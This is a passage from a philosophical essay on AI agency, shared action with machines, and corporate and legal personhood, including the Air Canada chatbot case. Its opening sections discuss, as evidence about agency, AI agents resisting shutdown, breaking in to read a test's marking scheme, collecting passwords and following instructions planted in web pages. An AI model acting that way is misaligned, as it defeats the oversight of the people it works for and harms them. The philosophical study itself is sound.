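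Agents' behaviour on unrelated tasks would be further evidence. If agents asked to translate a manual also set up secret message boards and collected passwords, and kept doing so when this only delayed the translation, the second reading would look very weak. It would also help to know what agents do once they have found what they were looking for. The exam better explains a burglar who reads the marking scheme and leaves than one who stays and searches the rest of the building.

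Unlike the thermostat, an agent may recognise a test and behave differently in it, which weakens these experiments. Researchers can read the reasoning an agent writes before it acts, but that reasoning doesn't always match what produces its commands. So they would also have to look inside the model, as Mini, Turner and colleagues did with the maze network.

Resistance to being switched off is weaker evidence than it seems. According to Facal, some people at the symposium thought that such behaviour might be a sign of emerging agency, and others replied that behaviour alone doesn't justify talk of genuine desires. Even if we talk of desires, an agent can't finish the shopkeeper's report after somebody has switched it off, so it may be resisting in order to finish the report. To test this, we would have to see whether it still resisted when it had nothing left to do.

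### The five questions

A language model with tools would behave differently if its acts had different effects, and it would usually change at once. After a single error message saying that a file is missing, for example, it can try something else. But if its transcript is gone the next day and it has no notes, it may look for the same file again.

Chai and Railton think that AI agents can experience setbacks and gains in pursuing their goals, and that penalties could teach them something. But it isn't clear that the agent is worse off if the sales report stays wrong, though the shopkeeper is. Long and colleagues suggest that satisfied desires are good for a being, but this would make success good for the agent only if it has desires, which Hattiangadi denies. Deleting the agent doesn't obviously harm it either, since a copy could take over in the middle of a sentence. So the answer to the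 second question is probably no, though this is less certain than it was for the thermostat.

The agent's goals come from several places. The shopkeeper provides the task, training provides the tendency to do what users ask, and the agent forms sub-goals as it works. Jeff Sebo, who co-wrote *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, warned the symposium against holding AI to stricter standards than humans, who are also shaped by their biology and upbringing. He is right up to a point. An employee also gets her tasks from her boss, but she usually has some other aim, such as paying the rent, that gives her a reason to accept them. Nobody has found anything comparable behind an agent's willingness to correct sales reports.

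*Can it find new means?* It does so better than any of the earlier machines. The break-in is an example, though an unwelcome one, just as a driver who gets round a closed bridge by crossing somebody's garden has still found a new route.

The hardest question is whether the model can revise its ends. It drops sub-goals easily, and if the shopkeeper asks, it will write a sensible paragraph on whether her report is worth correcting. It may also refuse a harmful request, though developers have usually trained it to do so. Sometimes its end does change during a task. An agent reading web pages for one purpose may find an instruction to do something else and follow it. But this is more like a driver obeying a false road sign than one asking herself whether the trip is worth making. To count as having revised its end, the agent would need a reason for preferring the new one and the ability to reject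 the next instruction to change it.

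## The machine as partner in a shared task: more than a tool, less than a colleague

The shopkeeper gave her agent a task and went to serve a customer. Many people instead work alongside the machine, correcting it and taking its suggestions, and some say afterwards that "we" wrote the speech or fixed the bug. People don't talk this way about a hammer. Whether "we" is the right word depends on what doing something together requires.

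### What acting together requires

Two strangers who happen to walk down a street side by side aren't walking together, even if they move exactly as two friends would. The American philosopher Michael Bratman explains the difference by what the friends intend. The course notes *Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science* set out his conditions. For two people painting a house, they come to roughly this:

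1. Each intends that they paint the house together.
2. Each intends that they do so because both of them intend it, and through plans that mesh.
3. All of this is common knowledge between them, so each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on.

Plans mesh if the two people can carry all of them out. Their plans for painting a house mesh if one plans to scrape off the old paint and the other to buy the new, but not if one is set on painting the house red and the other on painting it blue.

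Collaboration requires both people to intend the outcome, not just to coordinate well. Strasser and Wilby imagine two people making hollandaise sauce, one of whom is helping only because a crazed chef is pointing a gun at him. His whisking may fit perfectly with the other cook's pouring, but he isn't truly collaborating.

A machine can coordinate quite well. A robot holding one end of a plank can lower it when the carpenter lowers hers. But it is doubtful that the robot intends that they build a shelf, which Bratman's account of shared activity requires. *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality* explains that he builds shared activity out of the intentions of individuals, without adding a group mind.

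This doesn't yet rule the robot out, because Bratman offers his conditions as sufficient for a shared intention, and there may be other ways of acting together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* mentions people whose combined actions cause severe environmental damage that none of them intended, though it leaves open whether they do this jointly. Bratman (2008), in *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, also restricts his subject to small-scale cases in which no participant has authority over the others, such as a duet but not an orchestra with a conductor. A machine that takes instructions is more like a member of the orchestra, but the comparison does little to show that the robot acts jointly, since violinists usually want the symphony to go well and nothing suggests that the robot wants the shelf.

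### The argument for an AI-stance

Strasser and Wilby think a person working with such a machine is doing more than using a tool, and that none of Dennett's three stances suits her situation. They take it as obvious that the physical stance won't help, and they argue that the design and intentional stances don't fit either.

1. The design stance claims too little. It suits objects with a fixed purpose, but some machines act in rational patterns within the domain their makers had in mind.
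2. The intentional stance claims too much. People easily take it to imply that the machine has the full range of human attitudes, or that it is morally responsible for what it does.
3. These machines can be very good at choosing means (instrumental rationality), but they can't choose or revise ends (reflective rationality).
4. So the person needs a stance that treats her partner as fully rational about means and as having no say about ends.

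They call this the AI-stance. With human partners, expertise about ends and means usually goes together. A good architect knows how to build a porch and also has views on whether the house needs one. With a machine, the person may be able to defer completely to it about the means while getting no guidance about the ends.

For the third step, Strasser and Wilby draw on Dennett's remarks about Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Dennett thought that Watson differed from people because it had no shifting goals that it had generated itself. He expected it to become a colleague rather than a tool if it could ever take a full part in giving and evaluating reasons. Strasser and Wilby add that this would require AGI, which they think is unlikely soon, "if at all". One of their reasons is the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which of the many things one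 knows are relevant to a decision.

The link to AGI is the weakest part of the argument. A ten-year-old who gives up the violin because she would rather play football has revised one of her ends without having an adult's range of abilities. A machine with all those abilities might still have no ends of its own to revise. If the AI-stance suits present machines, it does so because they don't weigh ends for themselves, and it would also suit a much more intelligent machine that didn't weigh them.

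The second step is aimed more at how people understand Dennett than at Dennett himself. Strasser and Wilby acknowledge that he doesn't tie the intentional stance to moral responsibility and that he recommends a separate "personal stance" towards moral beings.

### A weekend with forty letters

Suppose Nadia has forty letters that her grandmother wrote in Polish. Nadia and her cousins read only English. She wants to make them a booklet from the letters, and she spends a weekend working on it with a language model.

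| Stage | What Nadia contributes | What the machine contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Starting out | The aim of making a booklet her cousins will enjoy | A plan for transcribing, translating and sorting the letters |
| Undated letters | Her memory that the family moved in 1961 | An order based on which address each letter mentions |
| Style | The decision to keep her grandmother's rambling sentences | Two sample translations to choose from |
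| Letter 23 | The decision to leave it out | A warning that it describes a debt her uncle never repaid |
| Finishing | The judgement that the booklet is good enough | A check that every name has the same spelling throughout |

Nadia supplies all the ends and some of the means, such as the date of the move. The machine could produce its warning about letter 23 by reasoning about means alone, because a letter about an unpaid debt is an obstacle to making a booklet the cousins will enjoy.

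We can put the five questions to the machine, or to Nadia and the machine as a pair, and the answers differ.

| | The machine | The pair |
|---|---|---|
| *Would it behave differently if its acts had different effects?* | Yes, if Nadia or a tool reports the effects | Yes |
| *Is anything good or bad for it?* | Probably not | Only for Nadia, as far as anyone knows |
| *Where do its goals come from?* | Nadia and its developers | Mostly Nadia |
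| *Can it find new means?* | Yes | Yes, including some that neither would find alone |
| *Can it revise its ends?* | Not by weighing them for itself | Yes, because Nadia can |

The pair does well, but we can't credit the machine with everything the pair can do. Nadia and a pencil, taken as a pair, can also revise their goals, but only because Nadia can.

### A fourth stance, or the second-best use of an old one

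To predict the machine with the AI-stance, Nadia ascribes wants and beliefs to it, as she would with the intentional stance. She takes the wants from her own instructions and the beliefs from the letters, and expects the machine to choose sensible means. She doesn't expect it to change its ends, just as people who take the intentional stance towards a chess computer don't expect it to stop trying to win. So as a method of prediction, the AI-stance seems to be the intentional stance applied within a domain, with the ends already given.

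Strasser and Wilby partly answer this by distinguishing an observer's stance towards a machine from a partner's, and recommending the AI-stance only to partners. Besides knowing what to expect from the machine, Nadia needs to know what she can leave to it, what she must settle herself and whether there is any point in being cross with it. She might ask a human translator, "Would you print this letter?", and care about the answer because the translator has a family too. Under the AI-stance, she would not treat the machine's answer that way. The stance is more useful for deciding how to divide the work than for predicting the machine.

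As a policy, it makes one dangerous assumption, that the machine is fully rational about means. A chess player who overrates the computer plays too carefully, but Nadia can't read Polish, so if she overrates her machine, its mistakes will go into the booklet uncorrected. The crew of the *Royal Majesty* also trusted a machine about means when they relied on the ship's navigation system.

Machines that question their instructions raise another difficulty. If the machine asks whether Nadia wants the letters ordered by date or by subject, it is only asking her to specify her end. If it points out that she can't both keep every letter and stay under fifty pages, it is reasoning about means. Both fit the AI-stance. But suppose she decides to print letter 23 on the first page to humiliate her uncle, and the machine objects or refuses. This will surprise her if she thought it simply took its ends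 from her.

The machine's developers may have trained it to refuse such requests, so the refusal doesn't show that it has weighed humiliation against family peace. We can then keep the AI-stance by saying that the machine serves two sets of ends, Nadia's and the developers'. However, this makes the stance harder to use, because Nadia may not know what the developers wanted. It also makes the stance harder to test, because if we can attribute every objection the machine makes to an end that somebody else supplied, no behaviour will count as evidence that the machine has a say.

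Machines also influence people's ends, whether or not they have any of their own. If Nadia asks whether the booklet is worth making, the machine's answer may change her mind. Strasser and Wilby's description of machines as "completely silent" about ends is therefore wrong if it means that machines produce nothing about ends. But what they produce doesn't express a partner's wishes, so Nadia can consider the machine's reasons as she would consider reasons in a library book, without having to compromise with it.

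### Junior participants

In the slides for her talk *What are we doing when we interact with LLMs?*, Strasser (2024) says that she doesn't want to have conversations with language models, and that it would be terrible if her talk served only as training data for them. But she also thinks that some interactions with these systems can't be described as tool use.

Strasser and Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Quasi-Sociality*, look for something between tool use and proper social interaction. According to Strasser's slides, a quasi-social interaction draws on the person's social skills and isn't wholly fictional or pointless. The machine must have features that make some of the person's social reactions apt in more than a metaphorical way. A boy who scolds his teddy bear for being noisy is only pretending, because nothing about the bear could make the scolding apt. But when Nadia types "No, she was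 joking there", the machine revises the translation and looks for jokes in the next letter, so her correction has the effect that a correction has between people.

Strasser and Schwitzgebel suggest that future language models might be junior participants in asymmetric joint actions, in which one partner has much greater abilities than the other. For example, a father might bake a cake with his three-year-old daughter. She pours in the flour and stirs, but she has no plan for the cake, doesn't know what an oven does to batter, and may wander off. Her father plans for both of them, yet it is natural to say that they baked the cake together.

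According to Strasser, partners in even a minimal joint action must coordinate by anticipating each other's next moves, though they don't need a theory of the other's mind to do so. They also need some sense of commitment, meaning expectations of each other or a motivation to do their part. She allows that in the most minimal case only the human has this sense. A one-sided sense of commitment seems too weak a condition on its own. A gardener can feel committed to her tomatoes and expect things of them, so the machine must differ from a tomato plant mainly in its ability to anticipate its human partner.

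Besides the evidence about small children, Strasser gives two reasons for recognising such interactions. The first is that if machines are mere tools, it is harder to justify any social norms for how people treat them. The second is that researchers study human social behaviour by having people interact with avatars, which would be useless if interacting with an avatar had nothing in common with interacting with a person. People in these experiments may respond to an avatar as they would to a person, but it doesn't follow that the avatar is doing anything a person does.

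Strasser also warns that people may attribute too much to machines, and may even come to put them ahead of human beings. A third category also creates unclear cases, some between tools and quasi-social partners and others between quasi-social partners and full ones, so she prefers a gradual scale to three separate categories. Zebrowski and McGraw (2022), in *Carving Up Participation*, favour gradations too, and use the term "sociomorphing" to describe asymmetrical social interactions with machines without assuming that people are projecting human qualities onto them.

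Franda and Sansò (2025), in *Artificial interactive systems as non-social agents*, accept quasi-sociality for children and animals but not for machines. Children and animals have emotions, which help them connect with others even when they don't understand much. Machines have no emotions, so Franda and Sansò explore the view that machines are agents that act with a purpose but can't enter into genuine social relations.

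Emotions seem essential to some relationships. Nadia might reasonably stop thinking of someone as a friend if she learned that he had never felt anything for her. But two removal men who are indifferent to each other can carry a piano downstairs together. So the objection is strong against a machine friend but weaker against a machine partner in a task.

### Objections to the word "collaboration"

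Katie Evans, Scott Robbins and Joanna Bryson, in "Do We Collaborate With What We Design?" (2023), reject calling machines collaborators or co-workers. They agree with much of Strasser and Wilby's description, including that a machine may have considerable freedom in how it pursues ends that people choose. But they think collaborators must have roughly similar standing, so they take this description as a reason not to call the machine a collaborator.

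They also ask whose goals the machine serves. An employer usually owns the "co-worker" it gives its staff, and the employer's interests may differ from theirs. Suppose a call centre installs an assistant that suggests replies and also records how long each worker pauses. A worker who thinks of it as a teammate has misunderstood her situation, even if its suggestions are excellent.

This is a good reason to be careful with the word "teammate", but requiring similar standing is too strict. The father and his daughter don't have similar standing, nor do a surgeon and a student who holds the retractor. The point about ownership is stronger and shows a gap in the AI-stance, because telling a person that her partner has no say about ends may suggest that the ends are all hers.

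### Social agents without minds

Symons and Abumusab (2024), in *Social Agency for Artifacts*, go further than Strasser and hold that chatbots are already social agents. They object to "threshold" accounts, which set one strict condition for agency, such as consciousness or intentions, and exclude everything that fails it. They prefer to ask which kinds of agency a thing has, to what degree, and in which setting. A self-driving car may be very capable on a motorway but have almost no social agency, because it can't tell how drivers in Lisbon make room for an ambulance differently from drivers in San Francisco.

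To show that chatbots qualify, they apply the three conditions that Barandiaran and his colleagues proposed for the bacterium. A chatbot is an individual at the level of conversation, because the participants in a conversation can be told apart. It meets the asymmetry condition because it adjusts its replies according to its own internal constraints. It also follows norms, as DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow did with its 23 rules about how to converse.

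Barandiaran and Almendros applied the same conditions to language models and reached the opposite conclusion, mainly because they understood the third condition differently. For them, a norm has to be the agent's own, as the need for food is the bacterium's, and Sparrow's rules came from DeepMind. If following somebody else's rules were enough, a thermostat would have norms too. Symons and Abumusab also argue rather hastily for individuality. They say it begs the question to deny that people really converse with chatbots on the grounds that a conversation requires two agents. That is fair, but inferring a second individual because we call the exchange a conversation comes close to begging the question too.

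Their practical argument is better. Google announced a system that could attend meetings for people, make their points and take notes. If everybody sends one, the meeting as people knew it no longer takes place. An ethicist who looks only for harm to individuals may miss this, since each person saved an hour and nobody lost any privacy. But we can notice the harm without calling the system an agent, just as we can see that the car changed how people meet, court and shop without calling it one.

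### How readily people see agents

Strasser and Wilby think some interactions with machines strike people as genuine shared agency. Psychologists have long studied such impressions, beginning with shapes that nobody would count as agents.

In Heider and Simmel's 1944 experiment, people watched a short film in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moved around a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door. The psychologists simply asked 34 of the viewers to write down what happened. Only one described the film almost entirely in geometric terms. The others described the actions of living things, usually people, and many told stories of a bully, a fight and an escape.

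People respond more cautiously to robots. In "Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?" (2019), Serena Marchesi and colleagues asked how people explain what a childlike robot called iCub does. They showed 106 people 34 short picture stories about iCub, each with a mechanical and a mental explanation, and people moved a slider towards the one they preferred. In one story, iCub leans over during a card game, and the explanations were that it had lost its balance or that it was trying to cheat. The average rating was about 41 on a scale from 0 (fully mechanical) to 100 (fully mental), so people leaned towards mechanical explanations but didn't dismiss mental ones.

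We can't infer from the result what people believe about iCub. Somebody might prefer "it is trying to cheat" because it makes the better story, just as we say a cartoon mouse is hungry. People choosing between two ready-made sentences also couldn't express a third view, such as the one Strasser and Wilby recommend.

People also seem to feel less of a partnership with robots than Strasser and Wilby suggest. Symons and Abumusab cite a review of psychological studies in which people who worked with robots tended not to report a sense of acting jointly with them.

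Fluent conversation makes the impression much stronger. Shanahan (2025) observes that, as language models improve, even users who know how they work find it harder to resist the feeling that they are dealing with another mind. "Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test" (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports a related experiment. Each judge exchanged messages with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then had to pick the person. Judges picked GPT-4.5 73% of the time when the researchers instructed it to play a particular kind of human character, and 36% of the time without that instruction.

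In "The Influence of Mental State Attributions on Trust in Large Language Models", Clara Colombatto, Jonathan Birch and Stephen Fleming (2025) studied whether such impressions are related to how much people follow a model's advice. They had 410 people rate a model's mental abilities, then decide whether to change their answers in a task after seeing its advice. People who thought the model more intelligent took more of the advice. Those who credited it with more capacity for experience, such as emotions, took slightly less, if anything. So people can rely on a machine for its competence without thinking that it feels anything, which is roughly how they would treat it under the AI-stance.

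None of these results shows that the attributions are right. The viewers of Heider and Simmel's film saw a cardboard triangle as a bully. GPT-4.5 had the same parameters in both conditions, so the difference of 37 percentage points came from a change of manner, not from a new capacity to want or plan. It is also plausible that people see too many agents because mistaking wind in the grass for a lion wastes only a little time, whereas failing to notice a lion may do much more harm.

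The readiness isn't evidence against machine agency either, because people have the same readiness with each other and are usually right. To find out whether they are right about a machine, we have to test the machine itself, as the rewiring tested the thermostat.

### Agency as a relation

Some thinkers hold that agency depends on a thing's relations to others, not on a capacity inside it. The French sociologist Bruno Latour argued in *Reassembling the Social* (2005) that anything that makes a difference to a state of affairs is an actor, including a speed bump that slows a driver.

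A more recent version counts only effects that people experience and take into account. On this view, if one doctor ignores an ultrasound image and another bases his diagnosis on the same image, the scanner is an agent in the second case but not in the first, although it did the same thing in both. A die likewise becomes an agent when somebody rolls it to decide what to wear.

Anthropologists also study how people assign agency. In "Language and Agency" (2001), Laura Ahearn provisionally defined agency as "the socioculturally mediated capacity to act" and urged researchers to study how people talk about who does what. "The vase broke" and "the child broke the vase" may describe the same event, but only the second identifies someone to blame. Similarly, "the system rejected your application" has a program as its subject where it could have had a bank manager. Ahearn's definition still refers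 to a capacity, so it doesn't support the claim that agency is only attribution.

Relational views are useful because they focus on how much a machine influences a decision, which we can't learn from a list of its abilities. A doctor who follows every recommendation a scanner makes may have less influence over the diagnosis than the scanner does, even though the hospital's rules describe him as in control.

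But they don't explain why the doctor trusts the scanner and not the die. He trusts the scanner because it can detect a tumour, which it can do in both surgeries. If all attributions of agency are correct, the large triangle was an agent for 33 viewers and not for the other one, and nobody was mistaken. If only some are correct, something besides attribution must make them so. Defining agency by impact may avoid the problem with the triangle, but it makes the *Royal Majesty*'s navigation system an agent because the crew trusted it. We then need another word for what the crew could do and the system couldn't, such as changing course to avoid a sandbar.

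If something is an agent only because others treat it as one, we also have to explain what makes those others agents. A doctor who decides to rely on a scanner seems to be acting as an agent. If he is an agent only because somebody else treats him as one, we can ask the same about that person, and so on. So it seems that somebody must be an agent whether or not anyone treats them as one.

### Sharing the responsibility

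Suppose Nadia's grandmother called a neighbour by an affectionate nickname, and the machine translates it as an insult. The neighbour's daughter reads the booklet and is hurt. Nadia couldn't see the mistake, and the daughter can't sensibly be angry with the machine. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Strasser thinks the view of machines as mere tools leaves many such gaps, because it holds neither the person nor the machine responsible.

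She and Wilby propose that the human and the machine should share responsibility. The machine can process far more data than the human, and it may act too quickly for the human to intervene or in ways the human can't predict. They suggest that the human could therefore deserve a smaller share of the responsibility. The machine's share would cover only the task, so nobody would have to treat it as a full moral agent elsewhere.

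Symons and Abumusab describe a case that fits the first half of this proposal. When a driver brakes hard, the anti-lock system releases and reapplies the pressure on each wheel at intervals too short for anyone to notice. We can't hold the driver responsible for each of those adjustments. Similarly, after an accident on autopilot, we have to distinguish the car's decisions from the driver's before we can judge him. Symons and Abumusab want to find out how much to blame the driver and how much to blame the developers, and they don't conclude that anyone should blame the car.

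An obvious objection is that a machine can't be a target of blame. Strasser and Wilby concede that blaming or forgiving a machine seems senseless and that we have no idea how to punish one. Suppose we still assign 30% of the responsibility for the insult to Nadia and 70% to the machine. Nadia can apologise for her part. If nobody has to apologise for the rest, put it right or take more care next time, the gap remains and we have only measured its size. If the developers have to do these things, the 70% belongs to them, not to the machine.

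An excuse also doesn't have to transfer blame to something else. A postman who slips on ice he couldn't have seen isn't to blame for the broken parcel, and neither is the ice. Nadia may still be at fault, because she knew she couldn't check the Polish and could have asked somebody who reads it.

Strasser and Wilby's comparison with children makes their proposal harder to defend. They mention that when a parent and child act together, whoever makes the fatal mistake isn't always morally responsible for it. If the three-year-old puts salt in the cake because her father handed her the wrong jar, he should apologise. Responsibility here passes from the junior participant to the senior one, so if machines are junior participants, we should expect Nadia and the developers to answer for more, rather than less, of what the machine does.

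They also suggest that researchers look into whether machines could meet their responsibilities through liability insurance. An insurer could pay for reprinting the booklet. But insurers also pay for the damage when a tile falls off a roof, and the tile takes no responsibility for it, so insurance alone wouldn't show that a machine had taken responsibility.

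## The company and the chatbot before the law: being treated as an agent

Nobody knows how to punish Nadia's machine, but courts regularly punish companies, which aren't alive either. A company can own land, sign contracts, sue its suppliers and plead guilty to a crime. Lawyers call it a legal person, meaning it has legal rights and duties of its own. Some philosophers think companies really are agents, while others think their personhood is a useful fiction. The disagreement matters for machines because people who want to give them a legal status usually start from the example of the company.

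### A robot, a company and three conditions

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some groups are agents. Their simplest example of an agent is a small robot on a table with some cylinders. Whenever a cylinder falls over, the robot rolls across and sets it upright. Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, quotes the three features that List and Pettit require:

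1. The thing has states that represent how its surroundings are.
2. It has states that motivate it, by specifying how its surroundings should be.
3. It can process both kinds of state, and it intervenes when the surroundings don't match the specification.

In a later restatement of the example, Pettit adds that what the robot registers must keep shaping its behaviour while it acts. If the cylinder starts to roll away, the robot has to change course.

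A chain of bakeries has all three features. Its stock records represent how much flour there is, its business plan specifies how much there should be, and it orders more when there is too little. But a thermostat seems to have them too, since its strip indicates the temperature and its dial specifies what the temperature should be. So we can't learn much about what sort of agent a company is from these features alone.

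*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List 2021) gives a further reason to take a company's agency literally. Economists explain what firms do by ascribing goals and beliefs to them, and students of international relations do the same with states. List argues that if we can't explain a thing's behaviour without ascribing beliefs and goals to it, we have a provisional reason to think it has them, just as physicists have a reason to believe in gravity because their explanations need it. The pedestrians on a street don't pass this test. Workers on strike don't either, because we can explain a strike by what each worker intends.

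Someone might say the same of a company and explain its decisions by what each director wants. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, asks whether groups really exist and contrasts List and Pettit's view with one based on the psychologist Michael Tomasello's research, which starts from individuals who synchronise their intentions. List and Pettit's best reply to such doubts comes from a puzzle about voting.

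### Deciding what no member believes

Futility Closet's *The Discursive Dilemma* (2016) retells Pettit's example of three employees who must decide whether to give up some pay for a safety measure. Each will support the sacrifice only if she thinks that the danger is serious, that the measure would work and that the loss of pay is bearable. Suppose that their opinions are these:

| | Is the danger serious? | Would the measure work? | Is the loss bearable? | Make the sacrifice? |
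|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Joan | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Kim | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the three employees vote on the sacrifice itself, they reject it three to none. If they vote on the three criteria and let the results decide, each criterion passes two to one and the sacrifice goes ahead, although all three oppose it. If they vote on both the criteria and the sacrifice, the group holds that all the conditions for the sacrifice are met and that it shouldn't be made.

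They could avoid the contradiction by never voting on the criteria, but a group that lasts for years can't always do this. Suppose it agreed in January that the danger was serious, told the insurers in March that the measure would work, and agreed in May that everybody could afford the loss. In June somebody proposes the sacrifice. The group must either go back on something it has said or adopt a proposal that every member opposes.

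In 2002 List and Pettit proved that this problem is general. If a group counts every member equally and settles each question by applying the same rule to the members' answers to that question, its judgements on connected questions like these will be incomplete or inconsistent for some combinations of opinions, even when each member's opinions are consistent. To avoid this, the group can still base its judgements on what its members think, but it has to consider their answers to several questions at once.

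This shows that a company's view can differ from the view of everybody in it, but not that the company is an agent. The average of 3 and 4 differs from both numbers, and an average isn't an agent. A written rule, "accept if each criterion has a majority", would also produce the decision that all three employees oppose. The company is a better candidate for agency than the rule because it acts on the decision, for instance by deducting the pay and buying the equipment, and because it can notice and resolve contradictions between new and old decisions.

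### When nobody in particular is guilty

In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. It capsized within minutes, and 193 people died. An official inquiry found that the whole company was sloppy about safety. Prosecutors charged the company with manslaughter, but the trial collapsed in 1990. English law at the time required them to prove the guilt of someone senior enough for the court to treat as the company itself, and the failures were spread among too many people to prove this.

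List (2019) argues in *Group Responsibility* that certain organised groups can bear responsibility beyond that of their members, which supports holding companies liable in civil and even criminal law. Otherwise, a responsibility gap may remain even after every individual has taken their share of the blame. The British Parliament had already partly accepted this reasoning in a 2007 Act, which lets a jury convict a company of manslaughter because of how its senior managers organised its work, without first finding any of them guilty.

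A gap in responsibility isn't enough reason to blame something. List points out that a hurricane may do enormous damage for which hardly anybody is responsible, and this doesn't make the hurricane responsible. To count as responsible, he says, something must be able to judge right and wrong and respond to that judgement, have the information it needs, and control what it does. He thinks a well-organised company can meet these conditions. It may have an ethics committee that can stop a project, and outsiders can give it reasons to change its conduct and ask for its reasons in return.

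### How far the parallel reaches

List suggests that a company is a kind of artificial intelligence whose hardware is people. The University of Oxford's *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, an announcement for a workshop on this parallel, notes that group agency is sometimes called "a sort of artificial agency" because people create and shape corporations.

List sees no reason in principle why a computer system couldn't be responsible if a company can be. He doesn't claim that any system yet qualifies. He proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems to make high-stakes decisions only if the systems, or at least their legal representatives, can be held responsible. One way to arrange this is strict liability, under which the owner pays for any harm even if nobody was careless.

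*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a comment on List's paper, argues that requiring machines to be moral is too onerous, because moral machines are hard to build and there are other ways to check a machine's quality. This seems right for many uses. A hospital can test a diagnostic program on thousands of old scans without finding out whether the program can tell right from wrong. The comment also argues that agreements to transfer liability plausibly fill a gap only where there are independent reasons to hold a group responsible.

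Dai applies the conditions to language models. A model's parameters and current activity represent things, its prompt and fine-tuning motivate it, and it acts by producing text. It could therefore be an agent in List and Pettit's sense. But to be responsible, it would also need enough control to do what it judged better, and Dai doubts that it has this for many kinds of harm. For example, a customer-service program might work out that a refund would be fair but be unable to issue one. Dai contrasts this approach with a "volitional" one, on which an agent decides according to its own desires and AI systems aren't agents.

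A more basic weakness of the parallel is that people do a company's thinking. If the ethics committee stops a project, people on the committee understand why the project is wrong. One of List's referees made this objection. List replied that what matters is whether the company as a whole responds to reasons, however it does so, and that a machine might do so by other means.

The reply supports the case for the company's agency more than the case for the machine's. The company shows that an agent can be made of other agents and reach conclusions of its own that none of them holds. But because its members already understand things, it doesn't show whether something can be an agent when none of its parts understands anything. Brains are better evidence on that question.

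List acknowledges a related difference, which is that people make up a company but only build and run a machine. The machine is more independent because it can keep working when no one is there, but it also has to supply for itself whatever a company gets from its staff.

### Contracts that nobody read

Lawyers also use "agent" in a narrower sense, for someone who acts on behalf of another, called the principal. An attorney, for example, is a client's agent and owes the client loyalty. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, think the law on this relationship is a valuable guide to AI agents, particularly its rules about how much authority an agent has and when it may delegate. They don't require AI agents to have mental states like ours, and they treat who is liable for what such systems do as an open question.

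The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every American state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means that someone uses to initiate an action or respond to messages without a person reviewing it. Two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew what they were doing. If a bakery's program orders flour at three in the morning because stocks are low, and the mill's program accepts the order, the bakery and the mill have a contract even though both owners are asleep.

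An electronic agent isn't an agent even in the legal sense, because it owes nobody loyalty and nobody can sue it. The Act's official comments describe it as a tool with no volition of its own, and treat what it does as an act of the person who uses it. They add that programs might come to learn from experience and act autonomously, and that courts could then interpret the definition to reflect that.

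This becomes harder when a court needs to know what somebody believed. In 2017 a fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, led the firm B2C2's trading program to sell at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades and B2C2 sued. Under the law of mistake, the outcome depended partly on whether B2C2 had known that the buyers were mistaken about the price. Only programs had taken part in the trades, so in 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal asked what the programmer had known from the time he wrote the software until the trades. He hadn't known of any mistake, and Quoine lost, with one judge dissenting.

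Like Dretske with the thermostat, the majority traced the reasons for the program's behaviour back to its designer. They stressed that the program followed fixed rules. If a program had learned its own strategy, its programmer's beliefs might explain very little of what it did.

### The airline's chatbot

On 11 November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the date their ticket was issued. The reply also linked to a page where the airline stated the opposite, that it wouldn't reduce a fare after the journey.

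Moffatt paid full price for flights both ways and applied for the refund within a week. In February 2023, after months of emails, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The airline still refused to pay, and Moffatt took it to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from any of its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. The tribunal took the argument to imply that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". That phrase became famous, but it is the tribunal's description of the airline's position, not a quotation from the airline.

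The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was just a part of the website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there, whether it came from an ordinary page or the chatbot. Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal therefore found that Air Canada had made a negligent misrepresentation.

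The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, which was its figure for the difference between what Moffatt had paid and the bereavement fares with taxes. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. (The two ticket prices in the decision actually add up to ten dollars more than the tribunal's total for them, so Moffatt seems to have got ten dollars too little.)

Air Canada would probably have lost even if the chatbot had been as much an agent as any employee. If a clerk had given the same answer at the airport, the airline would ordinarily have been liable, because employers are liable for careless mistakes their staff make in the course of their work. One of List's referees suggests extending this principle to machines. Courts judge carelessness by an objective standard, so a machine could fall below it, and its owner could be liable, even if the machine had no grasp of right and wrong.

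We can learn very little from the case about what chatbots are. The tribunal had no evidence about how this one worked and didn't need any, since a misprinted leaflet would have led to the same result.

### Electronic persons

In a February 2017 resolution, the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to consider several ways of dealing with damage by robots. They included compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. The most controversial option was to make at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" in the long run, responsible for making good any damage they caused. Supporters compared this to the legal personhood of companies. Parliament also said in the resolution that, for the time being, responsibility had to lie with a human.

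In an open letter to the Commission in 2018, more than 150 specialists in robotics, law and other fields opposed the idea. They thought it rested on an exaggerated view of what robots could do and on the false belief that nobody could prove liability otherwise. They also argued that no existing kind of legal person was a suitable model. Giving robots the status of human beings would give them human rights. Giving them the status of companies would require people to represent and direct them, but the proposal was meant to deal with robots that nobody directed.

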